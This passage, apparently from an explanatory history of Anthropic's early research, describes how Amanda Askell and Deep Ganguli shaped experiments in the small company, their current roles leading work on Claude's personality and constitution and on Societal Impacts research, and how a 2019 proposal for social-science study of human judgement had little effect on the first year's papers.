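Askell's work moved closer to the centre of the research. At OpenAI she tested how readers judged a model that other people had designed. At Anthropic she helped decide what the researchers should try to make, and she trained the testers who supplied evidence on whether the researchers were succeeding. Ganguli was similarly free to propose experiments and run them himself. Clark and Lovitt were less involved in the research until the February paper, so the change did not apply to everyone with a policy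 job. The change may be due as much to the company's size as to principle. In a company of 17 people, there was no separate department to design the interface, so someone on the staff had to do it.

Ganguli started and still leads the team behind Anthropic's Societal Impacts research, which studies how AI affects people individually and collectively. Askell now leads the work on Claude's personality and is the main author of Claude's constitution, which Lawfare describes as a document of more than 20,000 words on the model's values and character.

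The 2019 proposal had much less influence on Anthropic's first year. Neither December paper includes an experiment in which people play the part of an AI, and no psychologist, economist or political scientist is known to have been on the staff. The testers could hardly tell the two largest models apart, which raised the kind of question about human judgement that Irving and Askell had wanted social scientists to study.
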